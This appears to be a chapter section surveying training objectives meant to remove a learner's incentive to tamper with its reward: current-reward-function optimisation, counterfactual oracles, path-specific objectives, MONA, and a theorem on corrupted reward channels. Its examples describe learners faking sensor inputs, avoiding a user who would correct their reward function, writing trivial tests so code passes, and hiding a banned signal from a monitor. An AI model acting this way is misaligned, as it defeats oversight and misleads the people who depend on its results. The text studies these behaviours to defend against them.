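A designer who cannot close every route from a learner's outputs to its reward can try to train the learner on an objective under which tampering brings no advantage. In the earlier calculation, tampering was advantageous when D · L was greater than G, where D is the extra chance of corruption, L is the extra reward that corruption brings, and G is the honest gap. Barriers lower D, while incentive methods leave D unchanged and try to keep L out of the sum that training maximises. Decoupled approval is one incentive method, and others change which reward function is used to evaluate the future, which episodes count, which effects count, or how far ahead rewards are counted.

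### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner scores each future state with whatever reward function is running when that state arrives. At step k, it maximises

the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over all later steps t,

where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the reward function implemented then. An action that changes Θ_t can raise the sum without improving any of the states. *Current-reward-function optimisation* replaces Θ_t with Θ_k, the function in use when the learner makes its choice. The learner predicts which states a plan would lead to and scores them all with today's function. Rewriting the function then gains nothing, because the new version never scores the plan. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

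They illustrate it with a small grid that contains a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. At each step, the learner receives

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so θ_d should be +1 and θ_r −1, but the program starts with these values swapped. Two tiles each flip one of the values when the learner stands on them. A third tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both values correctly.

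Assume the goal area has room for all three objects. An ordinary learner flips θ_d to +1 and pushes everything in, which earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step. The designers would value this at 1 − 2 = −1. If the learner instead judges the same plan by the function it started with, the plan is worth −1 + 2 = 1 per step, while pushing in only the rocks is worth 2. The learner then gains nothing by flipping θ_d, but it still plans to collect the wrong objects.

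Whether the user gets to correct the reward function also depends on whether the learner anticipates changes to that function when it plans. The function can change from one day to the next, so the learner may push rocks in for a while and then push them out again. A learner that anticipates such changes predicts that meeting the user will end its rock collecting. Today's function scores that outcome badly, so the learner walks around the user. A learner that ignores such changes plans as though today's function will guide all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on the direct route to the rocks, so it meets the user and ends up with the correct function.

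| Learner | Final values (θ_d, θ_r) | Pushes in | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1, +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Today's function, anticipating changes | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Today's function, ignoring changes | +1, −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The learner that protects its reward function most carefully does worst, because the function it protects is wrong. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between protecting the function and ignoring changes to it depends on whether it matters more to shield the function from accidents or to let the user change it. But a learner that ignores changes has no reason to seek correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have gone on collecting rocks.

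A related design avoids that problem by using the reward function that would have resulted if the learner had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The learner works out that the resulting function would reward diamonds, and collects the diamond regardless of where the user is standing. However, the learner may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

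These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the learner's actions. If people could read the function and were more helpful to machines whose functions looked cooperative, a learner could score higher under its current reward function by rewriting it.

### When the function is intact but its inputs are false

Scoring plans with the current reward function does not stop the learner from feeding that function false information. In another version of the grid, the learner sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, much like taping a picture to a camera lens. The learner can fill its view with fakes, walk to the goal area and collect the reward. This plan leaves the reward function unchanged and scores highly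 under it. Current-reward-function optimisation would remove the can robot's reason to rewrite the counting program, but not its reason to wave a gripper through the beam.

Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for this. One is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the learner is penalized for visiting the fake-diamond tile. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task. In this grid, it could reward the learner only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. But a designer who knew the right steps in advance could program them directly.

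The other remedy applies the reward to the learner's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A learner that has watched itself add fakes can still predict what it would see after clearing its view, and keeping track of the real diamond in its internal state helps it do so. The reward function must then interpret that internal state correctly. One predictor might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. This remedy therefore replaces the tampering problem with the problem of interpreting the learner's beliefs, which is much harder for a large neural network than in this two-number example.

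### A test on neural networks

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests the idea in standard deep reinforcement learning, where it had gone without a practical test for years. The method treats each new experience as a possible change to what the learner values. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the predicted one, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the original learner's current estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

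The experiments covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. One grid world was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a diamond earns 1 per step and a rock loses 1, until the learner presses a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. A simulated jointed arm could collect a one-off bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while the new method eventually performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward, which it never saw.

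This is good evidence that judging changes by present values can work, but the learner needed help to acquire the right values first. The method starts from a set of experiences free of exploits. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected these in versions without the exploit, such as one with no switch. For the robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the flaw. The main experiments also used the real simulator to predict what each copy would do. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the researchers dealt with the false inputs themselves by supplying a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

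The method also can't distinguish an exploit from a change in what the designers want. If the designers decided that rocks were valuable after all and raised the reward to 10 themselves, the learner would receive the same data as when it pressed the switch, and would presumably reject that data too.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle, the question-answering system from the sealed-room discussion, can raise its score by making its own predictions come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

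1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a program can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle outputs a prediction, o.
3. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and people read the prediction afterwards.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the prediction from everyone. This is an *erasure*. A program waits for the result and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)², so the oracle loses more the further it is from the truth.

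The oracle does best by predicting the average value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. Manipulating readers brings no reward, because the reward is 0 in every episode with readers.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, public predictions partly fulfil themselves. If a company would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, it earns 70% of that (4.2) plus 60% of the predicted profit when the prediction is public. An honest-looking prediction of 6 therefore produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An ordinary oracle, scored on its public predictions, would lose (7.8 − 6)² = 3.24 by predicting 6 and nothing by predicting 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This gives it an incentive to inflate the company's profits.

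Suppose the system erases 1% of predictions and scores only those. Predicting 6 then gives zero loss, while predicting 10.5 gives an average loss of 0.01 × 4.5², or about 0.2, so the oracle predicts 6.

That answer is wrong by 1.8 once people read it. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way, its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. The oracle predicts what would happen if it stayed silent, which is sometimes more useful to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks so that people can prevent them.

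The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when an answer is erased. If 1% of answers are erased, 500 scored predictions require about 50,000 questions, and each prediction can be scored only after the outcome is known. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. Nobody then has to hide real answers, but the quality of the predictions depends on that model.

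*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answers and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward. The diagram is accurate only if erased answers stay hidden and nobody can manipulate the program that scores them, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke state.

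A small leak may do little harm. If one in ten predictions meant to be hidden became public, the oracle's best answer in the example would move only from 6 to about 6.08. But this assumes that a leaked answer can only influence profits. If it could persuade someone to rig the scoring program, the gain might be far larger, and the original D · L calculation would apply again.

Some mistakes would make the design fail even without a leak. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate that people will read the second one's answer, and would then predict a world influenced by that answer. The questions must also have outcomes that a program can measure. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

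### Leaving one kind of influence out of the sum

A counterfactual oracle ignores every effect it has through its readers, but many systems need to count some of their effects on people and ignore others. For example, a news recommender should get credit for finding an article that suits its user, but not for changing the user to suit the article.

In their 2022 work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A user's political opinions are an example, and so is the program that computes a reward. Call the delicate part Z. Ordinary training scores an action a by

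U(a, Z as it would be after a),

where U is the total reward. A *path-specific objective* uses

U(a, Z as it would be after a default action)

instead. The action still gets credit for all its other effects.

Their example is a learner rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates reward as if the person were still on the path after the push. The short path then appears to earn nothing, so the learner takes the long one.

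The path-specific objective lets the learner push the person into the river without penalty, but the learner gains nothing by doing so. A fence along the river would make the push impossible, and a penalty would deter it if someone had anticipated the push and made the penalty large enough. The path-specific objective also gives the learner no reason to keep the person where they are. If the person falls in for some other reason, the learner takes the short path and collects its reward of 10.

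It is difficult to work out what Z would have been after an action the learner didn't take. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot reveal this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its present value. Current-reward-function optimisation uses freezing, with the reward function as Z. Decoupled approval is a closely related method whose default action is a second sample from the learner's own policy.

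They tested all three versions on the simulated news service in which population-based training had sped up changes in the users. Each version slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy that moves learners between groups of users, looked better at first but led to more drift in the end.

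None of the versions stopped the drift entirely. The researchers could also read each user's preferences directly from the simulation, which a real service cannot do. And someone has to decide which influences are delicate, a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the service as acceptable to influence.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

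MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, avoids the need to name the delicate parts of the world. Farquhar and colleagues, here a larger team at Google DeepMind, train the learner on one step at a time. The score for a step is

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later on. Rewards that arrive in later steps never flow back to earlier ones. A step that prepares some future tampering therefore earns nothing unless it looks like a good idea to the overseer.

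They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same step-by-step scores in the two that used language models.

In one experiment with MONA, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the learner trained without MONA was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner's program sorted the list. MONA got lower observed scores overall but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

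**Judging loan applications.** In the loan task described earlier, where the summaries were meant to leave out nationality, a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, so a learner that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1. The ordinary learner scored above 0.4 even though the monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The summaries described the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA scored close to 0.4, and switching the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

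On the 4 × 4 grid that Heath re-examined, the learner earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so a learner that blocks it first can push in a second box. If pushing in one box took 5 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two took 15, the learner would earn 0.95 the first way and 1.85 the second. The ordinary learner usually blocked the camera, while the MONA learner did the task as intended.

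The camera experiments also show how the two halves of the method depend on each other. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the learner optimised. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely, but when the approval was noisy, a learner that looked only one step ahead often failed to do the task at all. The learner did the task without cheating at a range of horizons between these extremes. In another test, they started MONA from a policy that always cheated, and training removed the habit, which shows that MONA can do more than prevent a learner from discovering how to cheat.

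MONA's drawback is that it won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved, so MONA would probably not have found it. They do prove that MONA can beat imitation. If approval comes from an expert's expected future reward, the result is at least as good as the expert. Their three experiments are little help in judging the drawback, because the extra reward that MONA gave up in them came from cheating. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, arguing that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

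MONA also does not prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step. In the programming task, the learner could still write code that recognised the expected tests and printed the right answers. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the steps may have to be smaller for more capable learners.

The frozen model in the loan task showed that approval based on real outcomes can bring the cheating back. Asking better forecasters doesn't necessarily prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

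### Why some trustworthy information is necessary

All these methods rely on something they assume the learner has not corrupted: today's function, the scores for hidden answers, the default value of Z or the overseer's forecast. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable.

They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would have collected in the same world. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever possible world is least favourable to it. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner can rule out neither any true reward function nor any way of corrupting it. Then, for every policy π,

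worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

So the cleverest learner can do at most twice as well, by this measure, as the worst one imaginable.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. For example, a household robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 for either. In one world, water has short-circuited the sensor, so the shower is truly worth 0 and baking is worth 1. In the mirror world, the shower is truly worth 1 and the baking reward is corrupted. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends k of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is k in the first world and 100 − k in the second. Whatever k is, one of these is at least 50, which is half the worst possible policy's regret of 100.

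The theorem covers arbitrary corruption, which is far worse than most designers face. An engineer usually knows, for example, that a wet sensor is less reliable than a dry one. The 2017 paper therefore adds the assumptions that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that designers have made corruption virtually impossible in some states, such as being back in the laboratory. A learner that tries to correct for corruption by Bayesian reasoning can still do almost as badly as possible, even in otherwise easy environments. Richer data helps more, because if someone in the laboratory can tell the robot how much reward a shower should give, the robot doesn't have to rely on a reading taken in the shower.

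### What the objective leaves open

A training objective can remove the reward for tampering without determining what the trained system does. Everitt and colleagues state that their analysis covers only the objective, not whether a learned system pursues it. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might tamper even if training never encouraged it. This matters most for a language model that has already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. If that training produced an interest in what graders reward, as the tests on o3 suggest it can, switching to a safer objective might remove the interest or only stop strengthening it. The camera learner's unlearning is encouraging, but it had only one form of tampering to unlearn, in a world of 16 squares.

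The path-specific objective gives a learner no reason to tamper, but the learner can still benefit from accidental tampering. In the ice cream example, a learner that picks a random action 10% of the time sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path because it is now clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. MONA has a similar gap. According to the MONA paper, a short-sighted learner can begin a long scheme if the first step happens to be rewarded for some other reason, and may then need only a short horizon to finish it.

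Rare accidents also add up. If a learner with no incentive to tamper has a one in 10,000 chance per step of permanently damaging its reward process, the chance of damage over 10,000 steps is about 63%. A barrier is still useful for such a learner, because making the accident ten times rarer reduces the chance of damage to about 10%.

### Incentives instead of isolation?

People often present incentive methods as the alternative to sandboxes, but the assumptions behind these methods are largely assumptions about isolation.

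| Design | What must stay free of the learner's influence |
|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The function in use now, and the information it receives |
| Counterfactual oracle | The hidden answers, and the program that scores them |
| Path-specific objective | The simulation or rule that supplies the default values |
| MONA | The overseer's forecast for the current step |

Opryshko and colleagues needed grid worlds without the exploit before their learner could resist it. The laboratory in the sequel to the 2017 theorem is safe because someone has made it safe. Farquhar and colleagues, discussing path-specific objectives, suggest that learners with no incentive to tamper with a system are most likely to be harmless when people can isolate that system, and they give the implementation of a reward function as an example.

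An ordinary sandbox has to protect the whole reward process throughout training, while letting through the outputs that the process evaluates. Clean starting data has to stay clean only until the learner has learned from it, and people can collect it before the learner exists. A hidden prediction has to stay hidden only until the result is in. Protecting the data or the prediction is a smaller job and easier to check. MONA has less of this advantage if its overseer is a person who has to read persuasive text.

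Incentive methods also make barriers more effective. A sandbox that would fail against a learner searching for ways to tamper may be adequate for one that would only tamper by accident. The protective effects of the two defences also multiply. With D at 0.001 and an honest gap of 0.5, tampering was the better choice once the corruption was worth more than 500. If an imperfect incentive method lets only 1% of the corruption count towards the objective, the threshold rises to 50,000. But this assumes that the two defences fail independently. A learner that could rewrite the scoring program inside its sandbox could probably also rewrite the code that keeps corruption out of its objective.
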